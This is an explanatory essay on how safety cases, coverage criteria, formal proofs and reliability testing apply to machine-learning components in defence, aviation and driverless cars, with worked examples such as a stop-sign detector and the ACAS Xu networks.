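The largest change came in January 2005 with Issue 3 of Def Stan 00-56. *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* (Hamilton, 2005) explains that the ministry stopped requiring particular processes and instead asked suppliers to justify their systems with explicit arguments and evidence. This made it easier to use commercial products, whose makers had rarely followed a military standard. Hamilton expected suppliers and the ministry's buyers to need new skills.

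In April 2005 the ministry declared Def Stan 00-55 obsolete. According to *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014), people had expected Def Stan 00-56 to provide guidance on safety-related software instead, but several attempts to write it failed to fill the gap. The obsolete standard was still one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, introduced a guide to best practice for developers working under Issue 4 of Def Stan 00-56. Another paper, *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4*, described whether the evidence is sufficient as one of the subtlest questions in a safety argument.

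The Ministry of Defence eventually brought back Def Stan 00-55, while keeping the goal-based approach in Def Stan 00-56. This counts against the strongest version of the view, that developers are better off without a list of methods. Once the ministry let developers choose their own methods, many still wanted to know which ones others had found acceptable.

### British policy on military AI

The Ministry of Defence applied the same approach to AI in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a policy usually called JSP 936, which covers every defence project that includes AI. Developers are to keep using traditional methods where these work, but the ministry considers it "neither possible nor appropriate to be prescriptive" about how they deal with the differences between AI and ordinary software.

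Developers of learned components often cannot trace high-level requirements down to low-level ones. Under JSP 936, they must instead show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirements. They must also analyse any safety risks specific to AI and include them in the safety case for the wider system.

The ministry uses the term "assurance risk" for the chance that the assurance process will fall short, for instance because requirements are imprecise or behaviour is unpredictable. If this risk is too great, the project must not use AI. If the risk is acceptable, developers may be able to argue that the AI is no riskier than what it replaces. For example, if people used to plan vehicle routes, an AI planner should fail no more often than they did. This test is reasonable, but it requires developers to know how often the human planners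 failed, which many organisations have never measured.

The policy's cover note describes it as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist. A year later, the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) still described the work as being at a "formative stage". Each defence organisation now has a senior officer who submits a yearly statement backed by auditable evidence but does not certify individual systems. Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, describes a newer handbook that gives suppliers templates, checklists and instructions to review their evidence throughout a system's life.

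Some of the old problems remain. Farrow (2026), in *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, found eight areas of difficulty in applying JSP 936, including whether evidence and arguments are adequate. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* reports that buyers have not yet turned the duty to monitor AI in service into concrete contract terms. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, want mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI.

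### Building an argument with AMLAS

JSP 936 tells developers to argue that a learned component is safe, but not how to construct the argument. The best-known method for constructing one comes from the University of York, where Kurd and Kelly had earlier set out safety criteria for neural networks. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published the first version in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues explain the method in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025), using the example of a car that has to recognise stop signs. The method is mainly for models trained on labelled examples before release, and not for large language models.

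AMLAS users draw their argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim goes at the top, and engineers break it into smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence. They also record their assumptions and the conditions in which the claim applies. The Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* recommends such diagrams because written arguments are often unclear or depend on unstated assumptions. AMLAS includes partly blank diagrams, called patterns, for developers to complete. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous.

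The work has six stages, and a problem found in one may send the team back to an earlier one.

To set the scope, safety engineers decide what the component must do for the car to be safe, without yet considering machine learning. In the example, the detector must find stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of video frames. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, and the detector must place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

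**Requirements.** The team turns these into measures that machine learning engineers use. Paterson and colleagues chose mean average precision, a score that combines missed signs, false alarms and position errors, and required at least 0.90. The detector must maintain that score in rain, fog, glare and varying light, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden.

**Data.** The team sets requirements for the pictures and checks that they are relevant, complete, accurately labelled and balanced between types of sign. In the example, the pictures came from Germany and the car was for British roads, so someone had to remove the irrelevant signs. The pictures must also cover every realistic combination of conditions. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of light, obstruction and damage:

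4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations

Some of these cannot occur, but there were too few pictures of heavy rain, so the team added artificial ones.

At the training stage, developers record why they chose a type of network and its settings. If several candidates meet the requirements, the developers have to decide, for example, whether to accept more false alarms in return for fewer missed signs.

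During verification, the team tests the chosen network on pictures that the developers have not used. These should include unusually hard but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign on a foggy evening. Mathematical analysis can also show how much fog would make the network's score drop too low.

**Deployment.** Engineers put the network into the car and show that it still meets its safety requirements there.

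Developers can easily make mistakes when they turn safety requirements into measurable ones. For example, they might test the detector on 100 stop signs, with the same number of frames for each, and calculate the percentage of all frames in which it recognises the sign. A detector that recognises 95 signs in every frame and always misses the other five would score 95%, but the car would drive past five stop signs. Mean average precision can hide the same failure. AMLAS users have to justify explicitly how they got from the safety requirements to the measurable ones, so a reviewer can object.

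### A worked argument for a pedestrian detector

A car's safety also depends on the code around its detector. At 30 frames a second, a false alarm in 1% of frames means about 1,080 false alarms an hour. The car can be safe at that rate only if other software ignores a sign that appears for a single frame.

A pedestrian detector makes the division between data and code clearer. Suppose a carmaker claims that its car will stop for a pedestrian on a crossing when driving at up to 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. If the car takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs

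13.9 + 13.9² ÷ (2 × 5) ≈ 33 metres

The carmaker therefore requires the car to recognise pedestrians at least 35 metres away. Its argument might include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What the claim mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The car can stop if it recognises someone 35 metres away | Brake tests and measured reaction times | Conventional engineering |
| The detector recognises enough pedestrians at that distance | Results on pictures the developers never used | Data |
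| Those pictures represent the streets where the car will drive | Records of places, weather, light, clothing and wheelchairs | Data |
| The labels are correct | A second person's check of a random sample | Data |
| The car runs the model that the team tested | Version records and matching outputs on both computers | Conventional code |
| The tracker does not lose a person after one missed frame | Code review and tests of each requirement | Conventional code |
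| The car slows down in conditions the detector cannot handle | Tests of the monitor, and test results that justify its limits | Both |

Engineers can support the claims about conventional code with the methods they already use under ISO 26262. These claims matter as much as those about data. In the 2018 Uber crash, better training images might have stopped the software from reclassifying the woman, but they would not have fixed the code that discarded her earlier positions.

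The claim that the pictures represent real streets is the hardest to support, because developers cannot check for situations nobody thought of. If this claim is false, developers can infer little from the detector's test score about how it will perform on the road.

AMLAS covers only the learned component, so York researchers also published a method called SACE for the whole system. According to the Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*, engineers use SACE to consider how the system interacts with its environment and include the AMLAS argument in a larger safety case.

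### UL 4600

UL 4600, first published in 2020, applies the same idea to autonomous vehicles. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, noted that the 2019 draft specified what developers should argue but not how. According to the draft's preface, following the standard "is not a guarantee of a safe automated vehicle". The standard was meant to let assessors check, in a repeatable way, how thorough a safety case was.

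UL 4600 contains long lists of hazards and other topics. Developers must address the mandatory ones and may leave out certain others if they explain why. The standard is therefore a compromise between letting developers argue freely and giving them a fixed list. Through these lists, a company that has never considered how its car should behave near a school bus can learn from others who have.

When they wrote, Braband and Schäbe knew of no complete safety argument published for any AI application. They suggested treating a model's mistakes as random failures and giving them a share of the failure rate that standards such as IEC 61508 allow for hardware. This would add a number to the safety argument, but developers would still have to show that the number was right.

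### The Nimrod crash

The main evidence against safety cases comes from an accident that did not involve AI. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had reached a hot air duct. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently produced a safety case for the Nimrod, but an independent review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found it worthless, according to Rushby's summary.

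BAE's engineers had listed the risk of fire in that part of the aircraft but wrongly rated it as improbable. They had also left many other hazards unresolved. Haddon-Cave found that people on the project assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

Nancy Leveson made a related objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Learned components make this worse in one respect, because nobody can find a network's mistakes by looking at its weights, whereas an engineer who doubted the Nimrod safety case could have inspected the duct and the fuel pipes near it.

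Rushby objects that a single team writing its own safety argument may lack the experience that goes into a standard. A standards committee can draw on many companies' past mistakes, and developers who follow its standard get a minimum level of safety that other people have tested. Rushby thinks the concern is greatest when parts of the argument are new, which is a serious difficulty because supporters most want to use safety cases for new technology. AMLAS patterns and the UL 4600 lists partly answer the objection, since many people can use and correct them, but they do not yet draw on decades of accidents and investigations.

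### Challenge and recorded doubts

One remedy is to have an independent reviewer challenge the argument. The Nimrod project already had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but it approved the work without examining it properly. A reviewer therefore needs enough time and knowledge to find mistakes, and enough authority to refuse approval. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, write them with the people who operate the equipment, and call them "risk cases".

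Robin Bloomfield and Rushby have tried to build the challenge into the argument. In Assurance 2.0, which they introduced in 2020, developers must record each reason to doubt a claim as a "defeater", then either answer it or openly accept the remaining risk. For the pedestrian detector, a defeater might be that all the test pictures of wheelchairs came from one hospital car park. The team could respond by collecting more pictures or restricting where the car drives.

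Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how well a piece of evidence separates a true claim from a false one. Suppose the claim is that the detector works at night, and a detector that does has a 95% chance of passing a test. If the test uses only daytime pictures, a detector that fails at night may have the same chance of passing:

0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1

A ratio of 1 means that the result gives no support to the claim. If the test uses night pictures and a bad detector has only a 5% chance of passing, the ratio is

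0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19

A pass is now strong evidence. Developers usually have to estimate these probabilities, so the calculation is most useful for identifying evidence that looks impressive but has little to do with the claim.

Recording doubts would have made it harder to ignore the Nimrod's unresolved hazards. But a team that wants approval can write down weak objections and answer those, so the method still depends on someone willing to look for serious ones.

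Bloomfield and Rushby are themselves cautious about using Assurance 2.0 for AI. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they wrote that engineers need to understand critical components thoroughly, and that this is infeasible for machine learning. They preferred to rely on run-time monitors, but accepted that a monitor for a self-driving car may need machine learning to see the road. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), they discussed the safety frameworks of AI laboratories, some of which have begun writing safety cases. They recommended Assurance 2.0 for decisions under these frameworks, but warned that critical systems need confidence orders of magnitude higher than everyday systems do, and that current methods for AI lack the theory to justify that confidence.

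## Whether traceability and coverage have a substitute in trained models

Neither traceability nor structural coverage works properly for a trained network. Dmitriev and colleagues found workarounds, but only up to level C. Engineers who want to use networks in more critical roles need a substitute but disagree about whether one exists.

### Full coverage from one test

A small feed-forward network, in which data pass from input to output without looping back, takes little code to run. For each neuron, the code multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. The network's size never changes, so the code's loops run the same number of times for every input. The only decision that depends on the input is whether a total is negative.

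A single picture normally makes some totals positive and others negative, so it runs every statement and produces both outcomes of the decision that checks whether a total is positive. That decision has only one condition, so the same picture also satisfies MC/DC, the strictest coverage criterion in DO-178C. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that one random input gave full code coverage for most of the networks they tested. A network with random weights would be useless, but one picture would still give full coverage of its code.

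Traceability fails because a network's behaviour depends on many weights at once. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, give an example with one input, *x*, two hidden neurons and an output that always equals the input. Weights of 1 and −1 produce this result:

max(0, *x*) − max(0, −*x*) = *x*

Suppose a network of two neurons is required to output the same number it receives. No single weight meets that requirement, and doubling the weights that lead into the neurons while halving those that lead out would change every weight but not the behaviour. An engineer can still see that one neuron handles positive numbers and the other negative ones, but nobody can do this for a network with hundreds of neurons. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, calls the traceability objectives irrelevant to networks because neither the weights nor the lines of code represent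 design choices that developers could trace to requirements.

For a trained model, MC/DC serves only one of the three purposes that Rushby identified, testing the executable code, and it does so weakly. Running the multiplication routine may reveal a mistake in it, but a single picture satisfies the criterion. Coverage no longer forces engineers to write detailed requirements, since a test for "detect runways" already runs all the code. It also cannot expose functions that nobody asked for, because these are in the weights, which the program uses on every input.

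### Counting active neurons

Pei and colleagues proposed measuring the neurons instead of the code. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test:

neuron coverage = covered neurons ÷ all neurons

The tool DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same job and alters a picture until the networks disagree and more neurons become active. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks without anyone labeling the altered pictures. One driving network correctly steered left on one picture but steered right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

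These errors were worth finding, but the tool sought both disagreements and higher coverage, so the experiment does not show that coverage helped find them. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, argued that the successes researchers had credited to high coverage more likely came from searching for inputs that fool the network.

The score also depends heavily on the threshold. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) give an example in which the same test covers 67% of six neurons at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75. At a low threshold, high coverage is easy to reach. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) cite experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly every neuron. They also found that errors remained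 after coverage reached 100%.

Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They used eight networks with 478 to 563,210 neurons. Four read handwritten digits, two classified small photographs and two steered a car. They altered sets of 100 pictures with two standard methods for fooling networks, adding a term to the methods that favored activating more neurons. They used the resulting 2,095 test sets to check whether higher coverage went with better tests.

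| What the researchers wanted from a test set | Results in which coverage clearly helped | Results in which coverage went with a worse score |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that the network gets wrong | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Pictures that look natural | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| A wide spread of answers from the network | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

In one case, Harel-Canada and colleagues started with 30 pictures of each digit and raised coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the pictures as "8", apparently because eights activate more neurons than other digits. They also examined pictures made by DeepXplore and a similar tool, DeepTest. Many driving scenes had turned completely white but were still labeled with their original steering angles.

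The experiment's design partly explains its result. A method that has to fool a network and activate more neurons at the same time will usually fool it less often, and the average success rate fell from 65% to 35% as the researchers gave more weight to coverage. They did not study test sets that reach high coverage because someone collected a wide variety of real pictures. Their evidence supports their conclusion that testers should not generate pictures simply to raise coverage, but they did not call the measure useless.

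Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) refined the measure in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* by concentrating on the neurons that matter most to the network's answers, and reported good results on several networks. Researchers have also adapted MC/DC to neurons. According to *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), one form requires tests to show that a change in one neuron's sign independently affects the sign of a neuron in the next layer. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, built a tool that measures this and five other kinds of coverage, and tried it on TaxiNet, a network for taxiing aircraft.

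Coverage criteria based on the signs of neurons resemble MC/DC only superficially. A condition in flight code has a meaning, such as "the landing gear is up", so an engineer who finds that it has no effect knows what to investigate. The sign of a neuron usually has no meaning that an engineer could check against a requirement.

The latest review, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026), is also discouraging. It examined a leading measure from 2023 that scores how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Suppose a neuron outputs +10 and −10 on two tests, for a variance of 100. Adding tests on which it outputs +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so a larger test set gets a worse score. The measure's inventors dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same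 pictures changed it by up to 10.4%. The measure also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop, which was the main use of coverage under DO-178C.

Kim and colleagues add that researchers still lack a good collection of real faults in neural networks on which to compare such measures. The evidence for code coverage is mixed too. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite a 2014 study that found no strong correlation between code coverage and the number of faults that tests detect. But a programmer can read a line of code that no test has run and work out what it does, which is rarely possible with an inactive neuron.

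### Covering the operating conditions

Under aviation's draft standard, developers list the network's operating conditions and check that the data cover them. The number of combinations grows quickly. With ten conditions and five values for each, there are

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations

An eleventh condition would raise this to nearly 49 million. One picture of each combination would say little about how often the network fails there. To show with 95% confidence that it is wrong less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 independent pictures without a mistake. For all the combinations, that comes to

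9,765,625 × 300 ≈ 2.9 billion pictures

Testers can settle for covering every pair of values. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125. Each picture covers 45 of these combinations, so a few dozen well-chosen pictures can cover them all. But they could easily miss a failure that happens only when the sun is low, the runway is wet and the markings are worn.

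Agogino and colleagues describe a more demanding measure called FLIP, which applies something like MC/DC to the requirements. Engineers write each requirement in formal logic, and the tests must show how each of its conditions contributes to meeting it. For example, if a detector must report a runway when the aircraft is within 3 kilometres and visibility is above 5, the tests must show the effects of distance and visibility separately. Engineers can also use the measure to find gaps in their data and generate examples that fill them.

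This restores one of the benefits of MC/DC, because engineers have to write precise requirements before they can measure anything. It also gives them a stopping point. But it covers only the conditions that engineers thought to list, and two pictures can match on all of them and differ in thousands of pixels, any of which might affect the answer.

Networks with only a few numerical inputs are much easier to test. Five inputs with 50 values each give 312.5 million combinations, which a computer could run in hours if a conventional program supplied the right answers to check against. Cofer suggests testing such networks at high resolution, or rounding each input to a value in the training data. With rounding, the network never receives an input its developers have not tried, so it behaves like a large table they have already checked.

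### Proving properties of a network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early version looked up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small networks to replace the table. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and outputs either "clear of conflict" or advice for the unmanned aircraft to turn left or right, gently or sharply.

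Katz and colleagues proved several properties of these networks, including that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does when that aircraft is close and on a collision course. Each proof covers every input in the stated range, including inputs nobody has tested.

The two-neuron example illustrates the method. When *x* is positive, the first neuron outputs *x* and the second outputs zero. When *x* is negative, the first outputs zero and the second outputs −*x*, which the network subtracts. When *x* is zero, both output zero. The network's output equals *x* in all three cases, which completes the proof.

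Once it is known which neurons output zero, the rest of the network is simple linear arithmetic, which standard software can solve. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons, and each of them may or may not output zero:

2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases

No computer could check them one at a time. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' program, searches for an input that breaks the property, and proves the property if it can show that no such input exists. During the search, it lets some neurons temporarily violate the rule about negative totals, corrects them as it goes, and splits the problem into separate cases only when it has to. Earlier programs could handle only 10 to 20 hidden neurons. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and a slightly larger network can take far longer.

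The proofs also depended on having something to prove. Goodloe points out that engineers already knew how to build collision-avoidance systems by conventional means, so they could write down exactly what the network should do. Nobody can do that for recognising a bird or a runway. For image networks, researchers usually prove that small changes to one particular picture do not change the answer:

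if ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ ≤ δ, then *N*(*x*) = *N*(*x*₀)

Here *x*₀ is the original picture, *N* is the network and δ is the largest change allowed. Goodloe suggests that researchers often study this property partly because they have few others to study. A network that mistakes a motorway for a runway can still satisfy it by making the same mistake on every slightly altered picture.

By 2026 researchers were working on much larger networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, ranked 13 programs on problems that still included ACAS Xu, but also vision transformers and VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The winning program calculates a range that contains each neuron's output, and divides the problem when the ranges are too wide to settle it. Size is now less of a barrier, but the questions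 about image networks mostly concern small changes to given pictures. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem".

Regulators would also have to trust the programs. The organisers of the competition often do not know the right answer, and they deduct 150 points for a wrong result but award only 10 for a correct one. Many of the programs also treat arithmetic as exact, but real computers round numbers, so a result very close to a limit may change from one machine to another.

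Aviation engineers have nevertheless begun to use such proofs. Cofer describes checking a Boeing collision-avoidance network with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. The network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended. MC/DC can reveal this kind of unintended behavior in ordinary code, but here the engineers first had to think to check for it.

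Collins also worked with EASA on using formal methods to meet objectives for learning. The work used a network that estimates how long a part will last. Cofer thinks simple networks could qualify even at level A with enough evidence of this kind. The authorities have not gone that far, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA is still exploring whether formal methods are acceptable evidence.

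### Tracing an answer inside the network

Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a network reaches its answers, is the closest thing to traceability. If engineers could identify the part of a network that recognises runway edges, they could link that part to a requirement and test it.

The neuron is probably the wrong unit for traceability or coverage in a trained model. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite research in which a single neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars. Researchers have since looked for patterns spread across many neurons, usually called features. In 2024 a team at Anthropic extracted millions of features from one of its language models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened that feature, the model kept bringing up the bridge, which is good evidence that the feature affected its answers. But the team said it had not found every feature,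 and DO-178C requires complete traceability.

Cofer lists a more modest technique of searching for patterns of active and inactive neurons that guarantee a particular property of the output. Engineers could use such a pattern as a partial, checkable explanation, but they would still have to work out what it represents in the real world.

No aviation authority appears to have accepted this kind of tracing as a replacement for traceability. EASA asks developers to explain a model's behaviour to engineers and certifiers, and Bezzecchi and colleagues mention images that highlight influential pixels as one possible method. Where developers cannot fully explain the model, EASA expects extra safety measures. The FAA's roadmap, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, will require applicants to show that AI decisions are traceable to requirements, but the FAA's agreement with Collins on the cruising-altitude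 network relied on the network's design, data and test results. Goodloe accepts that explanations help developers find mistakes, but sees no clear way they contribute to assurance.

### What each substitute can replace

| Substitute | Tests the code thoroughly | Forces detailed requirements | Reveals unintended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | No good evidence that it does | No | Sometimes, when a tool also searches for errors |
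| Coverage of operating conditions | Only as a side effect of running many tests | Yes, for the conditions engineers list | Only in the combinations they test |
| Formal proof | No, because it usually checks the model and not the compiled program | Yes | Yes, for properties engineers can write down |
| Interpretability | No | No | It may suggest where to look |

Conventional tests can check the code that runs the network. Operating-domain coverage and formal proof still need detailed requirements. For a small network with numerical inputs, engineers can combine proofs with dense testing to get evidence that is in some ways stronger than what MC/DC provides.

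Testers can find functions in conventional code that nobody thought to look for, but nothing yet lets them do this in networks that interpret images. A tester who discovers an unused branch in flight code, for example, can read it and ask why it is there. If a runway detector has learned to classify any long grey strip as a runway, testers will find out only if somebody thinks to test it on an image of a motorway.

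## Whether testing can show that failures are rare enough

Developers who cannot trace a network's behaviour to requirements can still measure its error rate, which is most of what machine learning engineers report. Aviation's software engineers refused to give a program a failure rate, partly because they doubted that anyone could measure a rate as low as aircraft need. If they were right, even an excellent test score cannot justify using a network in the most critical roles.

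### How long the test would take

Suppose a program fails on a fraction *p* of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence that the true fraction is below *p* need enough trials that a program failing at that rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For small *p*, this works out to

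*n* ≥ ln 20 ÷ *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

Showing with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in 100 trials takes about 300 trials without a failure. Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running at once would still need 34 years. If one of them failed, the total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours, even if nobody changed the program in response.

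Two papers published in 1993 made this the standard argument against proof by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center accepted, like Ladkin and Littlewood, that software could have a failure rate, but they did not believe that anyone could measure a very low one.

They considered two ways to shorten the test. The first is to run it faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and testers can check each in a tenth of a second, testing to aviation's levels would take about 16 months. But a flight control system takes ten or more inputs a second, so this method would save almost no time.

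The second approach is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. The last of those faults would take 340,000 years to cause a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that testing improves reliability more and more slowly because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In their data from a military-style command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults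 each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Their other calculation is about what a clean record should lead people to expect. If engineers have no other reason to trust a program, and it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of going another 1,000 without one, but only about one chance in a thousand of going another million.

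### What the calculation takes for granted

All these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the trials are independent and that neither the program nor its surroundings change. The leap-year program that Daniels and Tudor describe shows how wrong the assumption of independence can be. A thousand copies could run for nearly 9 million hours in total over a year without a failure, and they would still all fail on the next 29 February.

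The second assumption no longer holds once the program changes. Programmers who fix one fault may introduce a worse one, and Littlewood and Strigini called the possible harm from a bad fix "unbounded". They saw no way to regain confidence except to run the new version for a long time. They also warned that a failure rate applies only to a program in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

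Testers must also recognise a failure when they see one. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheap, fast computers had made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubts are then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. A runway detector's output is checked against labels made by people, who make mistakes far more often than once in a billion pictures.

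### What to do without a measurement

Butler and Finelli called the result a "terrible bind" because either society accepts a less demanding target or engineers stop trying to demonstrate the target by experiment. The committees behind DO-178 chose the second option. According to *The Use of Formal Methods*, a chapter on improving industrial standards, this problem is also part of why standards mostly regulate how people develop software rather than what the finished software does.

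Littlewood and Strigini thought this was the wrong lesson. As they read it, DO-178 required a very low probability of failure and then, because nobody could prove that software met this requirement, accepted "some other, insufficient method of certification". They preferred to design systems that do not need such reliable software. British nuclear guidelines took this approach. Safety software was never assumed to fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant needed other protection too. Eighteen years later, they were unhappy that people were citing their argument to defend DO-178.

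Their position also allows for testing where the target is modest. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Rob Ashmore of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory argued that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Ashmore concluded that standards are therefore unlikely to require such measurements, and that developers who only follow the standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

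IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing most strongly for validating systems at SIL 4. Daniels and Tudor point out that this is also where such testing is least practical, because it would take at least 300 million hours to demonstrate the required failure rate.

### The chance that a program is perfect

Rushby asked why more evidence that a program is correct should mean that it fails less often. He favours an answer from Antonia Bertolino and Lorenzo Strigini, and from Bev Littlewood. They suggested that engineers estimate the chance that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long people use it. Perfection is a stronger property than correctness, because a program that follows a bad requirement is correct but not perfect.

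A perfect program never fails, so only an imperfect one contributes to the risk:

chance of failure ≤ chance that the program is imperfect × chance that it fails if it is imperfect

Take a program that shuts down a chemical plant in an emergency. Assessors study its design and proofs and judge that it has a one in ten chance of containing a dangerous fault. Testers then run 300 simulated emergencies without a failure, which supports a failure rate below one in 100 even if there is a fault:

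0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

Testing alone would have needed 3,000 emergencies to support the same figure. Rushby notes that nuclear regulators do not allow this reduction in testing. They set the probability that the software is imperfect to 1 and rely on the tests. Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, and rely entirely on the development process to make imperfection unlikely.

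This approach is especially useful for software with a long life. Suppose a fleet will fly 100 million hours. A program that fails once in 10 million hours will fail about ten times. If engineers are 99% sure that a program is perfect, the chance that it ever fails is at most 1%, however long the fleet flies. The extra checks at level A make sense if they increase the chance of perfection.

But nobody knows how far checking reduces the risk. Rushby guessed from incidents involving software that recent aircraft software might fail at least once every 10 million hours. Allowing for the testing aircraft go through, he thought level A software might have about a one in 10,000 chance of being imperfect. To confirm that figure from experience, engineers would need about 30,000 level A programs with perfect records. Littlewood and Strigini complained that the industry had not collected data on how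 often "proved" properties turned out to be false. The theory explains why more checking should reduce the risk, but not why level A's extra checks should reduce it a hundredfold.

### Why a model with known errors cannot use this argument

Suppose developers test a runway detector on 10,000 independent approaches and it misses the runway on five. The detector is certainly imperfect, so the first number in the formula is 1 and the chance of failure equals the failure rate. The developers can be 95% confident that this rate is below about one in 950. They can lower that bound only by improving the network or testing it more.

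This weakens the case for copying DO-178's structure into the new objectives for learning. Independent reviews of conventional code can reduce risk by making it more likely that no dangerous fault remains, but they can't do this for a detector already known to make errors. A second review of the labels is worthwhile only if it makes the network miss fewer runways, which the developers would have to show by testing. Generalisation bounds do not help either, because they limit the error rate without showing that it is zero.

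A network that passed every test would be in a slightly better position, but its developers would need some reason to think it might be perfect. A proof could provide that reason for the properties it covers, as with the ACAS Xu networks, but not for the task of recognising a runway.

Developers can apply the argument to a run-time monitor instead. Rushby cites work he did with Littlewood which shows that engineers may multiply the main system's failure rate by the chance that its monitor is imperfect. If a network makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 landings and the monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, then

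0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

This kind of multiplication works for two networks only if their errors are independent, and experiments have repeatedly failed to find that independence. A monitor that may be perfect doesn't need independent errors, because if it is perfect it catches every dangerous mistake, including those on the hardest inputs. But the monitor must be able to recognise the danger, and no simple program can recognise a truck on the runway. Engineers also have to count the harm from false alarms.

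### Driverless cars

People crash cars much more often than airliners suffer catastrophic failures, so carmakers have an easier target. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they met it. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the zero-failure rule, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before they sold the cars.

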